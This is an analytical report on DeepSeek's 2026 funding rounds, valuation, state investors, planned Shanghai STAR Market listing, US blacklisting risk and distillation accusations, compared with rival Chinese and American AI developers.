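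Many more companies invested indirectly. Thirteen listed companies put money into Monolith's fund, including the video site Bilibili, the drinks chain Mixue, the AI chip designer MetaX and Zijin Mining. 杨 reported that DeepSeek wanted investors whose businesses could help it, and that even some industrial companies it accepted had to invest through an investment firm's fund. Some internet companies in the round are due to start working with DeepSeek.

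杨 also reported that some investors who could have taken part calculated their expected return after taxes and fees and decided to wait.

DeepSeek's need for this much money is harder to explain. In May, Liang had doubted that he could buy even 20 billion yuan's worth of chips in 2026, and the first round had already raised 51 billion. But he had also said that the first round would not pay for training a model as large as he thought the best American ones were. The two rounds together raised about 156.5 billion yuan, three times as much as the first alone, which may be enough if DeepSeek can get the chips. The price was also attractive, at over 40 percent more per share than in the summer, and investors without votes were asking for more shares than DeepSeek had offered. Liang could take their money with little effect on his control, even if DeepSeek would not spend it for a year or two.

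### What the company records confirm

The reported valuation implies the price of the new shares, which the register does not give. According to IT之家, DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16,447,496 yuan to 19,918,707 yuan. At a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, each yuan of the old capital was worth about 30,400 yuan. At that price, the 3,471,211 yuan of new capital cost 105.5 billion yuan, matching the total the press had reported in October.

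Chengyan's part of the new capital was 3,438,974 yuan, so its partners paid about 104.5 billion yuan. Tencent's 9.5653 percent of that is 10.0 billion, which matches its reported investment, and Monolith's 7.1740 percent is 7.5 billion, the reported size of its fund. Most of the other percentages also give round amounts, which would be unlikely if the total were wrong.

The register also lists a much smaller figure for Chengyan, 3.44 billion yuan in registered contributions, which readers could mistake for the money invested. This figure equals 1,000 yuan for every yuan of DeepSeek capital that Chengyan holds, plus 5,000 yuan from its general partner, Chengce. The partners apparently chose the 1,000-to-1 ratio for convenience.

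Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) and several Chinese outlets give the post-money valuation as 615.5 billion yuan, but the pre-money valuation of 500 billion plus the 105.5 billion raised is 605.5 billion. At 615.5 billion, the new shares would have made up 17.1 percent of DeepSeek, but the register shows 17.4 percent. The higher valuation may be an addition error, or it may include staff options not yet in the register.

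Judging by the records, Chengli and the national AI fund are the only possible buyers of the remaining 0.16 percent of DeepSeek, worth about 0.98 billion yuan, which did not go to Chengyan. No other shareholder joined the register in November. Liang's direct stake and Chengen's stake both represent the same capital as before the round, so neither bought any of the new shares.

The fund is almost certainly the buyer. 腾讯科技 reported in September that the fund planned to invest again, and The Information later reported that it had. Only the register's full list of shareholders and their capital could settle the question.

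At the second-round price, Liang's remaining economic stake of about 67.42 percent was worth some 408 billion yuan on paper.

### The state's 27 percent

Yicai relayed a report that state capital supplied 27 percent of the second round. The list of partners largely supports this. China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities and China Life are state-controlled, and so is the investment bank CICC, which invested through a subsidiary and a fund. Together they put in about 26 billion yuan. Adding the national AI fund's 0.98 billion brings the total to 25.6 percent of the round. A fund linked to the chip maker SMIC, whose largest shareholders are state-owned, supplied another 1.7 billion, which would raise the total to just over 27 percent. The original report may have counted a different combination of investors.

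In either case, 27 percent of the new money bought only about 4.7 percent of DeepSeek, nearly all of it without voting rights.

The true share of state money is probably higher, because some of the private funds also have state investors. For example, a state investment platform from the city of Hefei was among the new investors named in September but is not one of the 31 partners, so it may have invested through one of the funds.

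This is a large change from the first round, when the national AI fund and the state investors identified in Monolith's fund supplied about 5 percent of the outside money. One likely reason is the size of the second round, since few private Chinese investors can invest 8 billion yuan at once. The telecom companies also run data centres and sell cloud services to businesses, so they could become DeepSeek's suppliers or distributors. The second round gives more state-owned companies a financial interest in DeepSeek's success, but it doesn't give the government more votes. These companies may be useful to Liang when he needs electricity, land or large customers.

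### Preparing to list in Shanghai

Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list DeepSeek and that a listing was not his goal, according to Yicai. By mid-July 2026, the company was talking to accountants and banks. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) reported that DeepSeek aimed to finish its financial statements by the end of December, apply in late 2026 or early 2027 and list during 2027.

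DeepSeek chose the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. On 9 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare the listing. 金融界 cited a source who confirmed the choice of CITIC but said that the bank was still examining the company and had not signed a formal agreement. CITIC then invested 8 billion yuan in the second round, which gave it a right to the gains on about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek. The bank may therefore end up vouching for a company in which it has a large investment.

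In late September DeepSeek appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao. He was born in 1991 and had been a partner at Hillhouse's venture capital business. He had also worked at Tencent's investment arm. As an investor, he worked on investments in ByteDance and in two of DeepSeek's competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax. Given this background, the appointment may have had as much to do with the second round as with the listing.

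An application by the end of December looks difficult. According to DoNews' *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026), a company planning to list in mainland China normally has to register for a period of "tutoring" by a securities firm before it can apply. The tutoring usually takes at least three months. DeepSeek had no tutoring agreement on 9 September, and the November reports on its plans still mentioned no registration. It also has to become a joint-stock company before applying, but the company register still listed it as a limited company in November. Early 2027 is more realistic. Outsiders might not notice an application immediately, because the STAR Market now lets some technology companies submit documents for a confidential first review.

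The timing of the preparations fits the listing rules. An applicant must normally have operated for three years, and DeepSeek passed that mark in July 2026. One of the STAR Market's standards for companies without profits requires revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the latest year. DeepSeek's revenue was about 47 million yuan in 2025, but it had already taken in 475 million by the end of July 2026. Another standard sets no minimum revenue, but a company with sales can make its case more easily.

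### What a listing would change

A prospectus would have to include DeepSeek's audited accounts, its main suppliers and customers, and its dealings with businesses that Liang controls. The most interesting of these would be High-Flyer, his hedge fund group, whose money and chips DeepSeek has used. According to DoNews, DeepSeek itself had only 20 insured employees in 2024, the year it released V2 and V3, so related companies probably employed most of its staff. DeepSeek would have to show that it can operate independently of them and trades with them on fair terms. It could ask to withhold trade secrets and state secrets, which might well include details about its chips.

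The STAR Market also expects an applicant's core technical staff to have been stable for the previous two years. DeepSeek would have to explain whether the researchers who left in 2025 and 2026 were core staff. This gives Liang another reason to keep the remaining researchers, besides the harm that departures do to research.

Liang could keep control after the listing. Large companies usually have to offer at least 10 percent of their shares to the public. If DeepSeek issued that many new shares, his economic stake would fall to about 61 percent, but he would still control about 90 percent of the votes. Public shareholders could vote, which Tencent and CATL cannot, but they would not have enough votes to defeat him.

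Public shareholders might put more pressure on Liang in other ways. A listed company has to publish results every quarter, and investors can sell after a bad one, whereas DeepSeek's private investors accepted a long lock-up. A falling share price would also reduce the value of employees' options, so researchers could start to care about quarterly results even if Liang did not.

Employees have the most to gain from a listing, because they could eventually sell shares to the public. But those who exercise their options after the listing must normally keep the shares for three years.

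A listing in 2027 would give the outside investors a market price for their shares long before they could sell them. The reported five-year lock-up on first-round shares would last until about July 2031. 腾讯科技 reported that the second round's lock-up might be only three years, to match the listing rules. That lock-up would end in November 2029, so Tencent could sell its newer, more expensive shares almost two years before its older ones. Even after a lock-up ended, Chengyan would be the registered owner, so its partners would depend on Liang's company Chengce to carry out a sale unless their agreement says otherwise.

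One person in the financial industry told 腾讯科技 that DeepSeek could be worth 1.5 trillion to 2.5 trillion yuan after listing, or roughly 2.5 to 4 times its second-round valuation. At those prices, a 10 percent offering would raise 150 billion to 250 billion yuan. The lower figure is about what the two private rounds raised together. The person gave no calculation for the estimate and may have had an interest in a high price. 证券时报 cited market participants who thought DeepSeek was already expensive because its valuation reflected three to five years of expected growth.

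### The American blacklist and the distillation charge

On 16 June Reuters reported that the US government had come close to blacklisting DeepSeek. According to the Reuters article in the Miami Herald, in 2025 a committee of several departments approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a company on this list. The committee also approved adding CXMT, in which DeepSeek later invested, and more than 100 other companies.

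The Commerce Department had not published the additions because it wanted to avoid worsening relations with China, two sources told Reuters. In a reply relayed by 观察者网's *“美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企”* (2026), the department did not address DeepSeek and said only that it regularly used the list and other tools against bad actors. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman urged the United States to stop politicising trade and technology, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

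DeepSeek was benefiting from a general pause in additions to the Entity List. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that the department had added companies every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. No later decision on DeepSeek has been reported. But the committee has already approved the addition, so the department could act quickly if relations with China got worse.

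The case against DeepSeek rests largely on claims by American officials. One senior State Department official, whose evidence is not public, told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

Blacklisting could make Chinese investors' money much less useful to DeepSeek, though they could still own the company. In May, Liang expected nearly all the machines arriving over the following months to contain Nvidia chips. Nvidia's best chips already require American permission, and blacklisting would make that permission harder to get and extend the restrictions to ordinary software and parts. Huawei has been blacklisted since 2019, so its chips would be the obvious substitute. The programming tools from September would therefore help DeepSeek if it could not get Nvidia chips,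 but they cannot make up for a shortage of Huawei chips.

DeepSeek also faces accusations about how it trains its models. Early in 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories had illicitly extracted capabilities from Claude. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not in itself illegal, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

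How much DeepSeek gained from this is disputed. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek could not have copied its own advances, such as V2's design for using less memory, from another model's answers. But good answers are useful training data, which DeepSeek was short of. If American companies blocked distillation, DeepSeek would have to produce more of that data itself, and by Liang's account more money would not speed up that work much.

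## The valuation and DeepSeek's rank among Chinese AI companies

DeepSeek never announced a valuation for its first round, and reports put it between about 330 billion and 400 billion yuan. The company register and the notices of listed companies that invested point to 351 billion yuan, or $52 billion. At that price, DeepSeek was worth more than any other unlisted Chinese company that mainly develops AI models. Zhipu, which is listed in Hong Kong, was worth nearly twice as much in mid-June, but DeepSeek had overtaken it by September.

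### Deriving the June price

The lowest figure is probably a rough currency conversion. EMSNow gives the valuation as "above CNY 330 billion" in its headline and more than $50 billion in its text. At June's exchange rate, $50 billion was about 338 billion yuan, which may have been rounded down to 330 billion.

The highest figure came from a single source, who told Jiang and Chen that DeepSeek was worth about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion) after the investment. That equals a valuation of 350 billion yuan plus the 50 billion raised. The source may have added the new money to a figure that already included it.

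The records allow a direct calculation, by dividing each investor's payment by its stake.

| Investor | Payment, million yuan | Stake in DeepSeek | Implied value, billion yuan | Range if the stake is rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chengli, all partners together | about 29,900 | 8.52% | 351 | 351 |
| Monolith's fund | 2,900 | 0.8265% | 351 | 351 |
| National AI fund | about 980 | 0.28% | 350 | 344–356 |
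| Andon Health | 750 | about 0.21% | 357 | 349–366 |
| By-Health | 130 | 0.04% | 325 | 289–371 |

The payments by Monolith's fund, Andon and By-Health come from the listed companies' own disclosures, while the other two rest partly on press reports. Monolith's figures are the most precise. They appear in the notice from Korrun, which indirectly holds 0.0114 percent of DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), a Reuters report, calculated 350.88 billion yuan from them. (The $67 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars.)

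By-Health's figure looks like an outlier only because the company rounded its stake. At a valuation of 351 billion yuan, 130 million yuan buys 0.037 percent, which rounds to 0.04 percent. 证券时报 estimated a range of 320 billion to 350 billion yuan from the Korrun and By-Health notices, and the rounding explains the lower end.

The register also makes it almost certain that the investors agreed on a pre-money valuation of 320 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. DeepSeek had registered capital of 15 million yuan before the outside investors joined, and it issued another 1,447,496 yuan of capital in July. At a valuation of 320 billion yuan, each yuan of registered capital would cost about 21,333 yuan, and the new capital would cost 30.88 billion. That is exactly the sum of Chengli's 29.9 billion and the national AI fund's 0.98 billion. Adding it to 320 billion gives 350.88 billion, the value Reuters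 calculated from Korrun's notice. So many figures are unlikely to fit a round number by accident.

This may also explain how the investors treated Liang's 20 billion yuan, for which he received no shares in July. If they valued DeepSeek at 300 billion yuan before any new money and then added his contribution, they would get 320 billion. The reported pre-money valuation in May was $45 billion, or roughly 300 billion yuan. No one involved has confirmed this breakdown, and the records would look the same if the investors had settled on 320 billion directly.

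Reuters cautioned that the notices do not show whether the investors bought new or existing shares, or whether all the shares carry the same rights. The register shows that the shares were new, because DeepSeek's capital rose by the amount the new shareholders received. It gives only partial information about the shares' rights. The national AI fund got votes and the partners in Chengli did not, but the prices they paid were within about 2 percent of each other. Investors evidently placed almost no value on a vote that Liang could always defeat.

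### Was DeepSeek China's most valuable AI start-up?

The closing led to claims, including one by Li (2026) in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, that DeepSeek was now China's most valuable AI start-up. Jiang and Chen more carefully called it "one of" the most valuable and noted that Zhipu's market value was $95 billion. Whether DeepSeek ranks first depends on which companies count as start-ups.

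| Companies counted | DeepSeek's rank in mid-June | Companies ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted companies that mainly develop AI models | first | none |
| The same, plus listed ones | second | Zhipu |
| The same, plus large technology groups with their own models | fifth at best | Zhipu, Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba |

DeepSeek's lead over other unlisted developers was larger than most comparisons suggested. These usually put Moonshot's value at $30 billion, but 李 (2026), in *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍*, reported that this was the pre-money price of a round that had just opened. The round Moonshot was finishing in May valued it at a little over $20 billion, up from $4.3 billion at the end of December 2025.

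Investors often use "start-up" to mean a company that has not yet listed. Li's claim is right under that definition if it also excludes ByteDance, which is unlisted and valued itself at more than $330 billion when it offered to buy back employees' shares in 2025. Excluding ByteDance is reasonable because it earns most of its money from advertising and its video apps. It is harder to justify leaving out Zhipu, which was founded in 2019, listed only in January 2026, and sells much the same product as DeepSeek. A ranking of specialised AI developers by how highly investors valued them should include Zhipu.

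Zhipu's lead over DeepSeek depended on the week. Its market value was $52 billion in early May, about the same as DeepSeek's valuation in June. It was $80 billion by 8 June, according to *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026). On 15 June, the day before news of the closing of DeepSeek's round reached China, Zhipu's shares rose as much as 48 percent.

### The ranking by December

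| Company | Value | Date | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $92 billion as reported, $90 billion by the register | November 2026 | second round, including the new money |
| Zhipu | $66 billion | early September 2026 | stock market |
| Moonshot | $50 billion | early September 2026 | round still open |
| MiniMax | about $7 billion | 4 December 2026 | stock market |
| StepFun | not announced | January 2026 | private round of just over 5 billion yuan |
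| OpenAI | $852 billion | March 2026 | private round |
| Anthropic | $380 billion | February 2026 | private round |

Yicai Global reported a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan for DeepSeek, and the register implies 605.5 billion, but the difference doesn't affect the ranking. The two American valuations are included only for scale, because both companies have grown a great deal since early 2026. Even so, Anthropic's November valuation was about four times DeepSeek's, and OpenAI's was more than nine times DeepSeek's.

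DeepSeek passed Zhipu over the summer. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) put Zhipu at $66 billion on 3 September and DeepSeek at about $74 billion, the valuation under discussion in its second round. Zhipu would have had to gain 37 percent after that to match DeepSeek's November valuation, and its shares are volatile enough for that to be possible. They rose 8.5 percent on the morning of 1 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026), and were up 20 percent on the morning of 4 December. They also had sharp falls in the autumn, including one of more than 10 percent on 15 October. DeepSeek was probably still first in early December, but this is less certain than the table suggests.

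MiniMax, worth $17.7 billion in June, had the largest fall in market value. 伊 (2026), in *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*, put its value at HK$61.8 billion after a 12 percent rise on 7 December, which implies about HK$55 billion ($7 billion) at the previous close. The fall would have been larger without a rally in early December. 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026) reported that the shares were up 48 percent by 10 a.m. on 4 December.

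Moonshot's valuation rose fastest. The company raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation in a round that closed in July, then immediately sought more at $50 billion, not counting the new money, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.) Moonshot has since applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, so its shares may soon have a market price too.

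### Revenue and rivals' prices

DeepSeek's 2025 revenue, about 47 million yuan, could not support the June price by any ordinary measure. The round valued the company at roughly 7,500 times that revenue. However, sales were growing very quickly, so the ratio varies enormously depending on which months are counted.

The two most useful revenue figures come from people with knowledge of DeepSeek's finances, cited by The Information. *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reports revenue of 475 million yuan for January to July 2026, and *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports a yearly rate of $1 billion in September. Sacra's estimate for September is the same but may well come from The Information, so it is weak confirmation.

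| Company | Value | Revenue at a yearly rate | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, June price | $52 billion | $121 million (January–July average) | about 430 |
| DeepSeek, June price | $52 billion | $450 million (Sacra's estimate for July) | about 115 |
| DeepSeek, November price | $90 billion | $1 billion (September) | about 90 |
| Zhipu, June | $95 billion | $283 million (first half of 2026, doubled) | about 335 |
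| Zhipu, September | $66 billion | $283 million (first half of 2026, doubled) | about 235 |
| Moonshot, June | $30 billion | $300 million (June) | about 100 |
| OpenAI, March | $852 billion | $24 billion (early 2026) | about 36 |
| Anthropic, February | $380 billion | $14 billion (February) | about 27 |

The Moonshot figures come from *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rows are not all comparable, because a fast-growing company looks less expensive when its revenue rate is based on one recent month. DeepSeek was more expensive in June than Zhipu relative to average revenue over several months, and about as expensive as Moonshot relative to its latest monthly rate. It seems fair to conclude that DeepSeek's price was normal for a Chinese developer in 2026, and that all of these developers were very expensive compared with the American leaders.

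That conclusion doesn't establish what DeepSeek is worth. On revenue of $1 billion, DeepSeek would be worth $36 billion at OpenAI's ratio and about $235 billion at Zhipu's September ratio. Its November price lies between the two, and neither comparison is obviously better.

### Usage and model quality

DeepSeek's models have very many users, many of whom pay it nothing. 每日经济新闻 ranked DeepSeek first in its count of model use in early June, and in late November a single DeepSeek model reached a record 100 trillion tokens in a week. If DeepSeek had served all of those tokens itself while earning $1 billion a year, it would have received about 19 cents per million. That average is believable because AI agents reread the same text many times, and developers charge little for text they have recently processed. MiniMax, for example, charges 5 cents per million tokens for such text and 80 cents for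 new input.

But other companies can run DeepSeek's published models and keep the revenue, so high usage is worth less to DeepSeek than it would be to a company that keeps its models secret. High usage is valuable to investors mostly because DeepSeek might be able to charge more. The price rise in late summer suggests that it can, at least for now.

It is harder to argue that investors were paying for the best model in China. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, came close to the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI and set off a sell-off in technology shares, as DeepSeek's R1 had. China Money Network reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were discussing deals to offer it on their clouds. MiniMax released its M4 model around the beginning of December, and its founder, Yan Junjie, said it was probably the best in China. He is not a neutral judge, but three or four Chinese developers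 now have models good enough to make such claims credible. Even so, in September investors were willing to value DeepSeek at about one and a half times as much as Moonshot.

DeepSeek's reputation, research record and low running costs may explain part of that gap. State backing explains little of it, because the national AI fund led Moonshot's summer round and put far less into DeepSeek.

### Was the June price too low?

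Jiang (2026) reported in *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* that DeepSeek was discussing a second round at a $70 billion valuation within a month of closing the first. By November, buyers were paying 42.5 percent more per share than in the first round. DeepSeek's annualized revenue had more than doubled by then, so the shares had become cheaper relative to sales.

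Liang also seems not to have asked for the highest price he could get. He turned investors away and limited the sale to 8.8 percent of the company. A founder selling a small stake to chosen partners has good reason to leave them some profit, especially if he expects to need them again. On this view, the first-round investors got a discount in return for accepting his terms.

The second round is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Eight of the nine original outside investors bought again, and they had some reason to favor a higher price because it raised the value of the shares they already owned, although they also had to pay it for the new ones. The lock-up on the second round may be only three years instead of five. If so, part of the price increase was for the right to sell the November shares sooner.

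Stock market prices moved in the opposite direction. Zhipu lost about 30 percent of its value between mid-June and early September, and MiniMax lost 60 percent between mid-June and early December. Over the summer Moonshot, which was unlisted like DeepSeek, asked new investors for about 43 percent more per share than the last ones had paid. Moonshot's new model and DeepSeek's new revenue may explain some of the difference. But the split between listed and unlisted companies is a reason for caution, because people who thought Zhipu was too expensive could sell its shares, which nobody could do with DeepSeek's.

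### What the investors need from DeepSeek

The main argument that the June price was inflated is that it depends on a lot of growth. For an investor to earn 15 percent a year until the five-year lock-up ends in 2031, the share price would have to double. Because the second round increased the number of shares by 21 percent, the company would then have to be worth about 855 billion yuan ($127 billion), even without further dilution.

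If investors in 2031 pay ten times revenue, still a generous price for most software companies, DeepSeek would need sales of $12.7 billion a year. To get there from the $1 billion annual rate of September 2026, sales would have to grow roughly 70 percent a year for almost five years. If investors pay twenty times revenue, sales would have to grow about 47 percent a year.

Other AI developers have grown faster than this for shorter periods. Moonshot's annualized revenue, for example, rose from $100 million in early March to $300 million in June. DeepSeek could raise its prices further, and its gross margin of 82.9 percent means new sales would bring in a lot of money for research. But each of these advantages depends on customers having no equally good and cheaper model, and Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance are all trying to offer one. Liang has also told his investors that commercial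 results come second.

The June price looks reasonable for an investor who believed that DeepSeek would remain among the leading Chinese developers and eventually charge prices to match. It left little protection if either belief was wrong. The November buyers took a similar risk with better evidence of demand, but they paid 42.5 percent more.

### Comparing a private price with a market price

DeepSeek's $52 billion valuation and Zhipu's $95 billion valuation both come from multiplying a share price by the number of shares. They aren't directly comparable, because most of DeepSeek's buyers had to wait five years to sell their shares, while Zhipu's buyers could sell the same day. Appraisers commonly take 20 to 30 percent off the value of a share that its owner can't sell freely. Reversing such a discount would put DeepSeek's June value at $65 billion to $74 billion, still well below Zhipu's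 at the time. This adjustment is very rough, because five years is an unusually long wait and discounts are normally larger for longer waits.

Other differences push the private price up. A market price reflects the opinions of sellers as well as buyers, including short sellers, who profit if a share falls. Only investors who liked DeepSeek enough to accept Liang's terms influenced its price. Some of them, such as Tencent, CATL and the state-owned companies, may also have had business or political reasons to pay that ordinary shareholders would not have.

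The valuation also gives Liang's shares the same price as everyone else's. Buyers would normally pay extra for his shares because they carry control of the company, while the outsiders' shares carry no usable vote. But venture investors sometimes get rights that make their shares safer than the founder's, such as being paid first if the company fails. If DeepSeek's investors have such rights, pricing his shares the same as theirs would overstate the total. No report mentions any, but the partnership agreement is private.

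Zhipu's market value has a similar weakness. Hong Kong bars the controlling shareholders of a newly listed company from selling for six months, and large early buyers usually accept a similar limit. In June, five months after Zhipu listed, its market value may therefore have depended on trading in a fairly small number of shares. The fall in July came soon after such limits would have ended, though Kimi K3 came out that month and probably contributed.

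A private company's valuation stays fixed until its next funding round. DeepSeek's official valuation stayed the same from mid-June until the autumn, while Zhipu's changed by tens of billions of dollars. A ranking that mixes listed and unlisted companies therefore partly reflects how recently each unlisted company sold shares.
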